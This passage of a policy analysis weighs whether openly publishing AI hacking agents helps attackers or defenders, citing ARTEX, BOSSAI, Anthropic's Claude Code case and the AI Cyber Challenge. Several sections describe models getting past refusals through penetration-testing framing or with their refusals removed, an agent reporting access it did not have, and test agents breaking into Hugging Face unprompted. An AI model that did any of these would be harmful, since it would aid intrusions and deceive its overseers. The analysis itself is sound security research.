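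Researchers could run a cheaper trial with agents alone, testing all eight combinations of two models, two frameworks, and training or no training in the environment. This would show whether the components reinforce each other, as they may have done for Kong and colleagues. On AutoPenBench, the walkthroughs alone added two solved tasks and practice alone added two, but both together added seven. If effects combine like this, no component has a fixed share of the capability, and a release that is harmless alone could matter a lot to someone who already has the other parts.

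Such a trial would have to be much larger than most existing ones. Researchers need roughly 290 independent attempts on each side of the comparison to distinguish reliably between success rates of 20 and 30 per cent. Cochise used five runs per model, and AutoPenBench has 33 tasks. Detecting an interaction between components takes several times as many attempts as detecting the effect of one component.

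Repeating Kong and colleagues' experiment with the strongest open-weight models would also help. Training raised the number of tasks a weak model solved from 1 to 8 out of 33, but a model that already solves most such tasks might gain very little, or might learn to handle the hardest targets. This matters because the groups best able to train large models include governments and well-funded companies. A team about to publish a realistic environment could run a small version of this test by training one good open-weight model in the environment and reporting how much the model improves on other targets.

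## What attackers have done with published tools

Without controlled trials, people in the dispute mostly judge uplift (the extra capability a tool gives an attacker) from real break-ins. Investigators can often tell which tool an attacker used, but not whether the attacker would otherwise have used another free tool, written one, hired a specialist or given up.

### What would count as uplift

Suppose a gang used to break into 10 companies a month by hand and now breaks into 30 with a free agent framework. If the gang would otherwise have used a rival framework to break into 28, this release added only two victims a month, even though the gang's total rose by 20. Investigators can count the 30 break-ins and may know about the earlier 10, but they can only guess how many there would have been with the rival framework.

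Some changes would still be good evidence of uplift, such as beginners succeeding at break-ins that used to take an expert, break-ins becoming cheaper or quicker, or each operator reaching more victims. If the tool is responsible, the change should begin soon after its release and be smaller among attackers who don't use it. If all attackers speed up at once, better language models are a more likely cause than any one framework.

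Incident counts also tend to overstate the share of attacks that use published tools, because security companies can study a public framework's code and learn to recognise its behaviour. An attack that uses a private framework may look like the work of a human attacker.

### Testing tools before AI agents

Criminals and spies were using published security tools long before AI agents existed. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, released Mimikatz in 2011 to demonstrate that Windows kept passwords in memory in a recoverable form, a warning Microsoft had dismissed. In 2013 Microsoft let administrators turn off the feature responsible, but by then Mimikatz was a standard tool for intruders. NotPetya, a destructive program that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, contained code derived from Mimikatz. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence, which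 could surely have written its own version. Mimikatz probably saved it some work, but there is little reason to think the attack depended on Delpy's release.

Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for simulating attacks, gives better evidence of new users. From 2012, its maker sold it to vetted buyers for about $3,500 per user per year, but criminals used pirated copies. The security company Proofpoint found that malicious use rose by 161 per cent from 2019 to 2020. It attributed two-thirds of the 2016–2018 campaigns to well-resourced criminal gangs or state groups, but only 15 per cent of those from 2019 to early 2021 to any known group. This is roughly what one would expect if the tool had spread to less established attackers. But because sales were restricted, this history is better evidence of a good tool's appeal than of the effect of open release.

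Cisco's incident response team found Cobalt Strike in 66 per cent of the ransomware attacks it handled in one quarter of 2020. That year, the intelligence company Recorded Future looked at more than 10,000 servers that controlled malicious software. It found Cobalt Strike on 13.5 per cent of them and the free Metasploit framework on 10.5 per cent, though some of these servers may have belonged to authorised testers.

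Around 2019 and 2020, security professionals argued bitterly, often on Twitter, over whether researchers should publish offensive tools. Critics, many of whom investigated break-ins for a living, said that researchers were developing software for criminals for free. Supporters replied that defenders need to see an attack method to learn to detect it, and that serious attackers would build their own tools anyway.

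In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, compiled a list of 129 openly published offensive tools and looked for their code in malicious software and in reports of attacks. He found that attackers at every level used the tools, from petty criminals to state espionage groups. Many had copied small pieces of the published code into their own programs.

Litvak found that attackers made little use of free password-stealing tools, probably because criminal markets already sold better ones. They also rarely used tools that took real understanding to operate, however powerful. Litvak suggested that researchers could make their tools harder to use, or add unusual details that defenders could look for. Making tools harder to use is less effective with AI agents, because the language model can supply much of the understanding that the user lacks.

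### Whether public exploit code leads to attacks

Researchers have better data on single exploits than on whole tools. Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied about 76,000 flaws disclosed between 2009 and 2018 and found that attackers had exploited about 4,200 of them, or 5.5 per cent. Roughly half of the exploited flaws had public exploit code, compared with about 13 per cent of all flaws. That works out to attackers exploiting about 22 per cent of the flaws with public code and 3 per cent of those without.

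Publication may not have caused that difference, because a serious flaw in popular software attracts both researchers who publish exploits and criminals who write their own. Half of the exploited flaws had no public exploit code, so attackers often managed without it.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş compared attacks before and after disclosure in a 2012 study of 11 million computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, attacks on each flaw increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000. This comparison is more convincing because each flaw serves as its own baseline, but it measures the effect of disclosing the flaw, whether or not exploit code was also published.

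In 2015 Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with flaws they had disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. Earlier attacks can do more harm even if their number is the same, because fewer people have installed the fix.

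The Windows flaw BlueKeep allows an unusually clear comparison of attacks before and after an exploit was published. Microsoft released a fix in May 2019. Several companies wrote exploits over the summer but kept them private or sold them to customers. On 6 September, the Metasploit project published one. According to Microsoft, crashes of the affected Windows service then rose from about 10 to about 100 a day, probably because the new exploit was unstable. By the autumn, criminals were using it to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers. Some of the crashes may have come from authorised tests, and the self-spreading attack many had feared did not happen. Even so, the timing is good evidence that publication brought in attackers who could not, or would not, write the exploit themselves.

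### The AI cases of 2025

HexStrike AI connects language models to more than 150 existing security tools. Its developer, Mohammad Osama, published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that the security company Check Point claimed criminals were already using it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment. Its evidence was screenshots of forum posts in which alleged criminals discussed the tool. Check Point named no attacker or victim, and nobody had independently tested how well HexStrike worked.

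Amit Weigman of Check Point said that a task that might take a human operator days or weeks could now "be initiated in under 10 minutes". Starting an attack quickly is much easier than completing one. Osama told iTnews that he wanted to give defenders the speed that attackers were beginning to get from automation. The episode shows that criminals were interested in a published framework within weeks, but it is very weak evidence that the framework made them more capable.

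The campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is much better documented. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its general programming product, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each attack.

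The group built private software that connected Claude to familiar open-source testing tools, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. It had not downloaded a complete hacking agent. The published tools helped, but they had been available for years without a campaign like this. The capable model and the software that let it direct the tools were new.

The model's errors also slowed the group down. Its output included claims of access it did not have and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check the results. Irregular regards this checking as one of the practical barriers to fully automatic attacks. The company sells simulations of such attacks to AI laboratories and large organisations, so it may benefit when the threat looks large, but this point makes the threat look smaller.

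Cases like these were still rare. Google's investigation firm Mandiant concluded that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI and that most still came from "fundamental human and systemic failures".

### ARTEX and its many users

In September 2026 Google reported that a suspected criminal had used AI agents to collect thousands of login credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker built the system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and sets of written instructions. As in Anthropic's case, the central component was a general-purpose product. The agents fixed their own technical problems without an operator, although the attacker had first broken into the organisation whose cloud account they used.

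By then, attackers were also using ARTEX, a complete open-source framework. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that a Chinese engineer who publishes as Autumn-27 released it on GitHub on 26 July and said it was for learning and authorised tests. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a main agent divides the work among other agents. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user must connect one.

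The first well-documented victims were financial institutions in South Korea. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reported on 7 October that an unidentified attacker had taken data from them. The stolen records covered about 67,000 people. The next day, Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX from GitHub and denied any connection with the attacks, but copies were already circulating.

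On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a larger operation by a Chinese espionage group the company calls Vapor Panda. Over the 11 days from 17 October, the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Its targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telephone networks.

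The number of victims depends on the standard of proof. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed nine organisations where the group continued its activity after breaking in. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) cites CrowdStrike as saying that about 70 per cent of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence that gave it moderate confidence of a successful break-in. That is about 140 targets, though this figure is an estimate and the evidence for the nine confirmed cases is stronger.

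Vapor Panda used ARTEX with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. People chose the targets, supplied stolen information from earlier leaks and gave new instructions at decision points. The agents did most of the work in between. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that human intruders typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is at least 37 times as many commands, but the difference in work done is smaller if many of the agent's commands are useless.

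In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost $140, much less than a specialist earns in a day. The actual price depends on the model and any discounts, but even $1,400 would be a small expense for a state espionage service.

ARTEX probably helped Vapor Panda gain more access in less time but did not give the group a new mission, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026). The group had been active since 2021 and used familiar methods. The tool seems to have increased the number of victims per operator but added very little to what the group could do to any one of them.

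On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described ARTEX as one of a class of frameworks that were speeding up intrusions. Other attackers used it for different purposes. Microsoft attributed a compromise of the backup service of ConnectWise, an American software company, to another Chinese state group, Storm-0940. Amazon found that groups linked to China used ARTEX to steal access to AI models and then ran the agents on the stolen access, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026), so the price of the model hardly mattered to those groups.

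McCarthy and Ramati (2026), of the cloud security company Wiz, warn in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* against treating all this as one campaign. They were tracking a dozen, run by unrelated operators. One operator had attacked more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. Most of the attempts they describe in that campaign failed, but at least one led to extensive theft of code and credentials. They also saw attackers using rival open frameworks, a general-purpose agent framework called Hermes, and private systems.

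The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, issued on 13 November 2026, contains the strongest official claim of uplift, that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. The FBI also reports that some intruders gained administrator-level access in under three hours. If the claim about expertise is right, ARTEX allows people to run attacks they previously lacked the skill to carry out.

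The named cases do not support that claim very well. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 are professional groups, and nobody has publicly identified the attacker in South Korea. Better but indirect evidence comes from McCarthy and Ramati, who found that many operators leave their ARTEX control panels open to the internet, often with the default password. This suggests that many beginners are using ARTEX, but not that they are breaking into anything. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed panels between June and November, many of them belonging to researchers and testers.

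YAC News cites a finding that a ready-made ARTEX package, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor that let outsiders take control of the user's computer. There was no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

### The attack Google calls fully automated

On 16 November Google published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which described what its analysts believed was the first attack that AI carried out from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers built a system that Google named "exploit_agent". It watches for fixes to widely used software, writes exploits for the flaws those fixes repair, and uses the exploits without waiting for a person. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets, but Otto does not say how many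 victims there were.

Google inferred from comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but such comments are weak evidence because anyone can write them. Google did not name a group or state. The case Google reported is probably the first in which someone built a system for fully automatic attacks and used it on real targets, though OpenAI's test agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to.

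The system appears to be private, and it combined several commercial models with others that ran on the attackers' own machines. It is the best evidence that capable criminals can reach a high level of automation without a complete published agent. The attackers may still have borrowed ideas or code from open frameworks, which an outside investigator would find hard to rule out.

The same report described attackers using two published frameworks, Cairn and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations in Asia. It also described hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared within days after the makers of PHP fixed two flaws in October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. A public exploit is therefore a weaker sign of a usable attack than it was in the years Jacobs and Romanosky studied.

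Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, according to Google, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. The increase began before most people had heard of ARTEX, and a framework like ARTEX that mostly repeats familiar attacks cannot explain much of it. The growing ability of language models to find new flaws is a more plausible cause.

### One operator with twelve agents

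The BOSSAI case, which the security company Acronis reported on 4 November, comes closest to a test of what published frameworks can do without a good model. One operator in Taiwan built a network of 12 AI agents, partly from open-source hacking platforms, and used it to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis' *BOSSAI* confirms break-ins at universities and emergency services, and the theft of medical and personal data.

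The operator first tried commercial language models, which helped build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a flaw. Several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal, and some Chinese models produced lectures on computer crime law. The operator then switched to locally run models with their trained refusals removed. These were weaker, made frequent mistakes and produced more material than one person could read.

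The agents had instructions not to bother the operator and worked largely alone. As a result, they passed over some targets the operator might have wanted, including a Honduran military base they judged to be outside their task. Acronis presents the case as a sign of future attacks, but its findings show how much a poor model limits what attackers can do with good published tools.

The case still shows some uplift, because one person probably could not have attacked hundreds of organisations in 11 countries by hand with any success. But the operator was clearly a capable system builder, not a beginner who had downloaded a finished product. It is also unclear how much of the work the open platforms saved.

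The refusals are hard to reconcile with the FBI's finding that DeepSeek's cheaper models, the most common choice in attackers' copies of ARTEX, had no observable safeguards when the request was framed as penetration testing. The operator in Taiwan may have asked different models, or ARTEX may have avoided refusals through the way it presented the work, as ARTEMIS did when it got models to perform tasks they had refused in other frameworks. Acronis notes that nobody knows how the commercial models would have reacted to a forged letter of permission. If the framing gets past refusals, publishing a framework gives attackers a way around models' safeguards as well as convenience.

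### The Italian and Swiss warnings

In late November two European governments confirmed that attackers were using AI agents against organisations in their countries. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency had observed new campaigns using autonomous agents, according to Trevi (2026), in *Agenzia cyber*. Sky TG24's *Cybersecurity, come proteggere le aziende dagli attacchi hacker AI* (2026) describes the attacks as automated and extremely fast, and says the agency issued six basic rules for protecting networks. Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reports that the agency's director, Andrea Quacivi, told company and government leaders that neglected old technology could now be "fatal". These accounts do not name the attackers or the framework, or give the number of victims.

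Swiss figures on AI-agent attacks changed within days. On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the first confirmed cases, in at least two sectors. Its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* states that the attackers had succeeded in every case the NCSC knew of. Four days later, YAC News' *Switzerland confirms first AI-agent attacks, with four of five breaching systems* (2026) reported the director's figure of four successes in five attacks, three of them on critical infrastructure. By 2 December, attackers had targeted ten institutions in four sectors but succeeded in only three attacks, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026). In one of those three, they took data on about 8,000 users of a university.

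The apparent success rate fell from 100 to 30 per cent in eight days, probably partly because victims notice and report successful attacks first, while failed ones turn up only when people look for them. But the number of successes also fell, from four to three, which new reports of failures cannot explain. The agency may have reclassified a case or adopted a stricter definition of success. Other early figures on AI attacks probably have the same problem, including those from companies that do not publish corrections.

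The Swiss agency said the attacks were carried out "with the assistance of an AI agent", which leaves unclear how much of the work people did. It did not name a framework in its warning. The Swiss and Italian cases show that the threat had spread, but they do not help in deciding whether to publish a particular tool.

### Frameworks, models and the companies that report attacks

| Case | Framework | Language model | Who reported it |
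|---|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI, 2025 | Openly published | User's choice | Check Point, which sells security products |
| State-backed campaign, November 2025 | General product with a private control layer | Claude | Anthropic, which sells the model |
| Credential theft, September 2026 | General coding chatbot with written instructions | Not named | Google, which sells incident response |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | ARTEX, openly published | DeepSeek and one other | CrowdStrike, which sells detection and response |
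| French websites, November 2026 | Apparently private | Commercial and local models | Google |
| BOSSAI, November 2026 | Open platforms in a private network of agents | Local models with refusals removed | Acronis, which sells security and backup products |
| Swiss and Italian attacks, November 2026 | Not named | Not named | Government agencies |

ARTEX is the strongest evidence that open release helps attackers. Many unrelated groups adopted it within three months, and at least one attacked more organisations than before. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it saw about 45 attacks involving AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. The increase fits the timing of ARTEX's spread, but CrowdStrike had also just learned to recognise the framework, so it could have found more attacks even if attackers had not become more active.

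Free competitors to ARTEX, including Cairn and PentAGI, were already online, and ARTEX's documentation listed Cairn as a design reference, according to YAC News. Without ARTEX, some of its users would have chosen one of these or another open framework, such as CyberStrikeAI. These alternatives reduce the uplift from ARTEX alone, but not the combined uplift from all the open frameworks. ARTEX's use of Cairn as a reference is also an example of how one release makes the next one easier.

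The model seems to have mattered more than the framework in Anthropic's case and in BOSSAI. In Anthropic's case, a strong model carried out most of the attack with a private framework and ordinary tools. In BOSSAI, open platforms gave disappointing results until the operator found models that did not refuse the requests, and those models were poor. ARTEX combined an easy framework with cheap models that also did not refuse, so its success does not show which contributed more.

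Most of the companies that report these attacks sell protection against them, so they have a reason to make the threat sound new and urgent. McCarthy and Ramati tell readers which Wiz products detect the activity they describe, and Google's reports carry advertisements for its own security services. But these companies also see evidence from victims' networks that nobody else has, and some of what they publish does not help their sales. CrowdStrike's Meyers said that only the speed and scale of the attacks were new, and Acronis described at length the failures of the attacker it reported on.

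The reports are less independent than their number suggests. Google owns both Wiz and Mandiant, whose researchers worked together on ARTEX. The FBI took most of its case details from companies, including the figure of under three hours, which came from Microsoft. Versions of the FBI warning also differ on whether attackers got into customer accounts. One version says the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 accounts, while the version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says only that it led to attempted sign-ins. YAC News also reports attempts. Citing the first version would therefore count an unknown number of failed sign-ins as successful.

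CrowdStrike could provide much better evidence of uplift from records it probably already has. It has followed Vapor Panda for years, so it could publish how many organisations the group attacked and broke into each month before and after it adopted ARTEX. It could do the same for similar groups that kept working by hand or used private agents. If only the ARTEX users sped up, that would be good evidence that the framework helped them. If the groups with private agents sped up just as much, restricting open frameworks would have done little to stop them.

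## What defenders gain from published tools

Supporters of open release believe published agents help defenders at least as much as attackers. Defenders can check this more directly than break-in investigators can, because they run the agents on their own systems and count the results. So far there is good evidence that agents find real flaws cheaply. It is less clear that defenders can repair the flaws in time, or that they need a published tool to find them.

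### Ten professionals and an agent on a live network

The best direct comparison is the December 2025 test in which Lin and colleagues set ARTEMIS against ten security professionals. The target was a university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which outsiders could not reach directly. Each professional received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions, and up to ten hours to test the network. The agents worked from the same kind of machine as the professionals, and only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work counted. The score combined the technical difficulty of each finding with the harm it could cause.

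| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18.21 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | about $60 |

ARTEMIS is best known for placing second and for costing $18 an hour, but these results came from different versions. The version that placed second beat nine of the ten professionals and cost about as much per hour as a professional. The $18 version beat five of them, and almost half its reports were false alarms.

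The professionals together filed 71 reports, of which two were invalid, while the two versions of ARTEMIS filed 22, of which seven were invalid. If a staff member paid $60 an hour needs one hour to dismiss each false alarm, the cheaper version's five false alarms would cost $300, more than the $182 for ten hours of the agent's work.

Many of ARTEMIS's mistakes came from its inability to use a graphical screen. It reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control product through its web page, but ARTEMIS missed it and reported minor problems instead. Working without a browser helped once, when ARTEMIS got into an old server whose web page the professionals' browsers refused to open.

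Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint, so its main weakness was in recognising what to look for. Newer models may have less trouble with this.

The university gained from the test because its staff repaired the flaws that the testers reported. But the test was easier than a real attack, because the staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The test also doesn't show that the gain depended on publication. ARTEMIS ran on commercial models with the university's permission, and a tester with vetted access could have done the same work.

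### What the AI Cyber Challenge produced

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is a better test of openness because DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems. The scoring favoured repairs, with up to six points for a correct patch and at most two for an input that proved a flaw existed.

In the final, in August 2025, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in them. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of these and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. (DARPA first gave the total as 70, so some accounts report lower success rates.)

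The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste reports that outside reviewers reproduced 27 issues, though some were not security problems under the affected projects' rules.

DARPA's figure of $152 per task makes the work sound cheaper than it was, because it is the cost of one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on someone else's report, or a bundle of these. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' total spending on computing and models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. A single user would probably pay less, since the seven teams repeated much of each other's work.

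A more serious problem is that automated checks accept many bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the software flaws from the contest to Claude Code, an ordinary coding assistant. Experts then reviewed the 53 patches that passed every automated check and found that 20 were wrong. Some stopped the crash without repairing its cause, and one made an image program draw the wrong colours at the edges. The more accurate finalists did better, but 16 to 21 per cent of their patches were still wrong.

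The model use for this experiment cost about $120, and one person spent a week checking the patches. At $60 an hour, that week would cost $2,400, or 20 times as much as the model use. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that, in a separate review of 630 AI-written patches, the team behind the OSS-CRS tool found that 20 to 40 per cent were wrong.

### Who has used the released systems

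Four finalists published their systems on the day DARPA announced the results, and the others were due to follow within weeks. Many of the systems depended on the contest's computers and were hard to run elsewhere. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, while a volunteer maintainer may have one machine. OSS-CRS, which the Open Source Security Foundation adopted in April 2026, lets users run the systems on their own computers with a spending limit.

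Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid them $830,000 in bonuses for this. According to Woeste, one small academic team, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have patched 36 of them (58 per cent). They have patched about 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic sent far more reports and many were recent, but maintainers probably find it easier to keep up with a few dozen well-checked reports.

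The teams that built the systems have done nearly all of this work. Outsiders have been slow to adopt the systems, even though the code is free. Theori, which finished third, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some organisations did not understand how the systems would fit their networks, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission. In the biggest success with infrastructure, the runner-up, Trail of Bits, partnered with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices.

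Publishing the code made it much easier to combine rival teams' systems. OSS-CRS can run several of them together and choose the patch most likely to be correct. Diecks reports that this consistently matched or beat the best single system.

Even so, the open systems relied on closed models. Zhang and colleagues found that about 94 per cent of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The finalists argue that their tools are much cheaper to run than those companies' own products. Trail of Bits says a customer might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on those products without finding much. Trail of Bits makes a competing tool, but a system that uses a model only where ordinary software falls short should cost less.

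Attackers can use the released systems too, but they mostly get an input that crashes a program, which they still have to turn into a working exploit. Defenders get the same input and often a patch as well. This makes the contest's systems better candidates for open release than a framework such as ARTEX, which breaks into networks but doesn't repair anything.

### Whether practice attackers have produced better defenders

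Another argument for publishing attack environments is that automated defenders need opponents to train against, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Hicks and colleagues consulted 25 specialists for their April 2026 review of environments for training network defenders. Most such environments set the defending agent against an attacker that follows a fixed strategy, so the agent learns to beat that attacker and may fail when a real one behaves differently.

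Many environments also give the defender information that no real defender would have, such as whether an intruder controls a particular machine. Others make the attacker and defender take turns, although in a real network an intruder keeps working while the defender restores a server.

Success is also harder to score for a defender than for an attacker. An attacking agent can learn from a simple test of whether it reached the target, but a defending agent has to learn to keep intruders out while everyone else continues working. A badly chosen score can teach it to disrupt the network it protects. Hicks and colleagues give an example in which the agent loses 2 points when an intruder takes a machine, loses 1 for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 for leaving everything alone. If these values apply to every machine, the agent loses the same 1 point for restoring a receptionist's computer as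 for shutting down a hospital's patient records to restore them.

Hicks and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other, so that both keep improving. If that works, publishing strong attacking agents would help defence directly. But they present the benefit as a possibility and cite no case where a defender trained this way did better on a working network.

The nearest thing to a deployment in their review is a British defence programme that moved a defending agent from a simulator to a test system with real hardware. It had some success, but only after a lot of engineering to handle differences between the two. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US Army was still looking for agents that could defend its networks automatically in August 2026. An Army official worried that badly secured agents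 would give intruders something new to attack.

The AI Cyber Challenge had better results because a program can check part of a software repair by running the input that used to cause the crash. Its systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86 per cent in the final, though better models and changes to the contest also contributed to the rise. Practice at finding flaws does seem to help build tools that repair software, but there is little sign yet that practice at breaking into networks has produced agents that can defend them.

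### How quickly attacks and repairs happen

Finding a flaw with an agent helps a defender only if the flaw is fixed before an attacker exploits it. Published estimates of how long fixing and exploiting flaws take vary widely because they start from different events and cover different flaws.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives Google's average time to exploitation, measured from the release of a patch. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measures from the publication of a flaw to the earliest evidence of exploitation. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports the latest figure from the security company Rapid7 on how soon after disclosure attacks begin.

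The figures for repairs come mainly from companies that scan customers' networks. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises Verizon's annual study of breaches. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied for that study. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a separate estimate by the credit-rating company Moody's.

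| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Average time from patch to first attack, 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to first known attack, for 495 flaws catalogued in January–June 2026 | 80 days |
| Pogorelec | Share of exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure, July–September 2026 | 71% |
| CyberScoop | Median time from detecting a flaw to patching it fully, more than 13,000 organisations, 2025 | 43 days |
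| Abbasi | Share of cases still open 28 days after the US agency CISA lists a flaw as exploited, 2025 | 35% |
| Poireault | Median time to patch flaws known to be exploited | 87 days |

The figure of minus seven days means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. A few zero-days that attackers used secretly for months can make the average negative even when most attacks begin after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the average is (90 − 160) ÷ 10 = −7 days, although nine of the ten owners had time to install the patch. The trend is still worrying, because Google's figure was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

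VulnCheck's longer median includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting late. About 30 per cent of the flaws it counted were more than a year old when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. Attackers had exploited 23 per cent on or before the day of publication, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median fell from 120 days to 80 over the same period. So attackers are moving faster on flaws that are already public, which defenders can still fix if they act promptly.

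The median repair time in Verizon's data rose from 32 to 43 days in a year, and the share of CISA-listed flaws that organisations fixed completely fell from 38 to 26 per cent. Abbasi's data suggest that volume is the main reason. The number of cases to repair, counting each flaw on each machine, rose by 78 per cent in a year to 527 million. Organisations fixed more than ever before but still fell behind. Qualys sells software that automates repairs, so it benefits from this conclusion, but Verizon's figures also support it.

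The medians of 43 and 80 days cover different flaws, and Verizon's starts only when an organisation detects the flaw on its own network. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that defenders have five weeks to spare.

### Why one missed machine matters

Qualys also reports a median of only nine days from detection to repair. This is shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Qualys counts individual machines, while Verizon waits until an organisation has fixed them all. Attackers benefit from the time between the typical repair and the last one. If a company has 200 machines with the same flaw and repairs 98 per cent of them in the first week, four are still vulnerable, and an agent that tries all 200 will find them.

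The defender also has more to do than the attacker. Defenders have to confirm that the report is real, get or write a patch, test it, and install it without interrupting the service. A hospital may have to wait for a quiet night to restart a system. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators of critical infrastructure often run customised equipment on which it is hard to test patches, and some of it cannot be patched at all. An attacker can skip the testing and doesn't much care if an attempt crashes the machine.

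A published agent helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but only defenders then have to repair them. If an agent doubles the number of flaws a company knows about and the company can repair no more than before, it can better choose which to fix first, but its backlog grows. Attackers who run the same agent can use each flaw they find immediately.

Defenders may also have less time to fix a flaw before attackers find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents were given only a rough idea of a flaw and found it before the public patch. If agents can find a flaw from a rumour, keeping the details secret while maintainers prepare a fix gives less protection.

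Defenders have some advantages too. They can search their own systems openly and for as long as they like, and software makers can look for flaws before they release a product. One fix to a shared program protects everyone who installs the fix. An intruder who gets into one forgotten machine still has to reach something valuable, and good monitoring can prevent that.

VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the strongest models have so far been more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Attackers have exploited only about 1 per cent of the flaws AI is known to have discovered. That is encouraging, but the figure probably excludes flaws that criminals found with AI, since they have no reason to disclose their methods.

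### Gains that depend on open release

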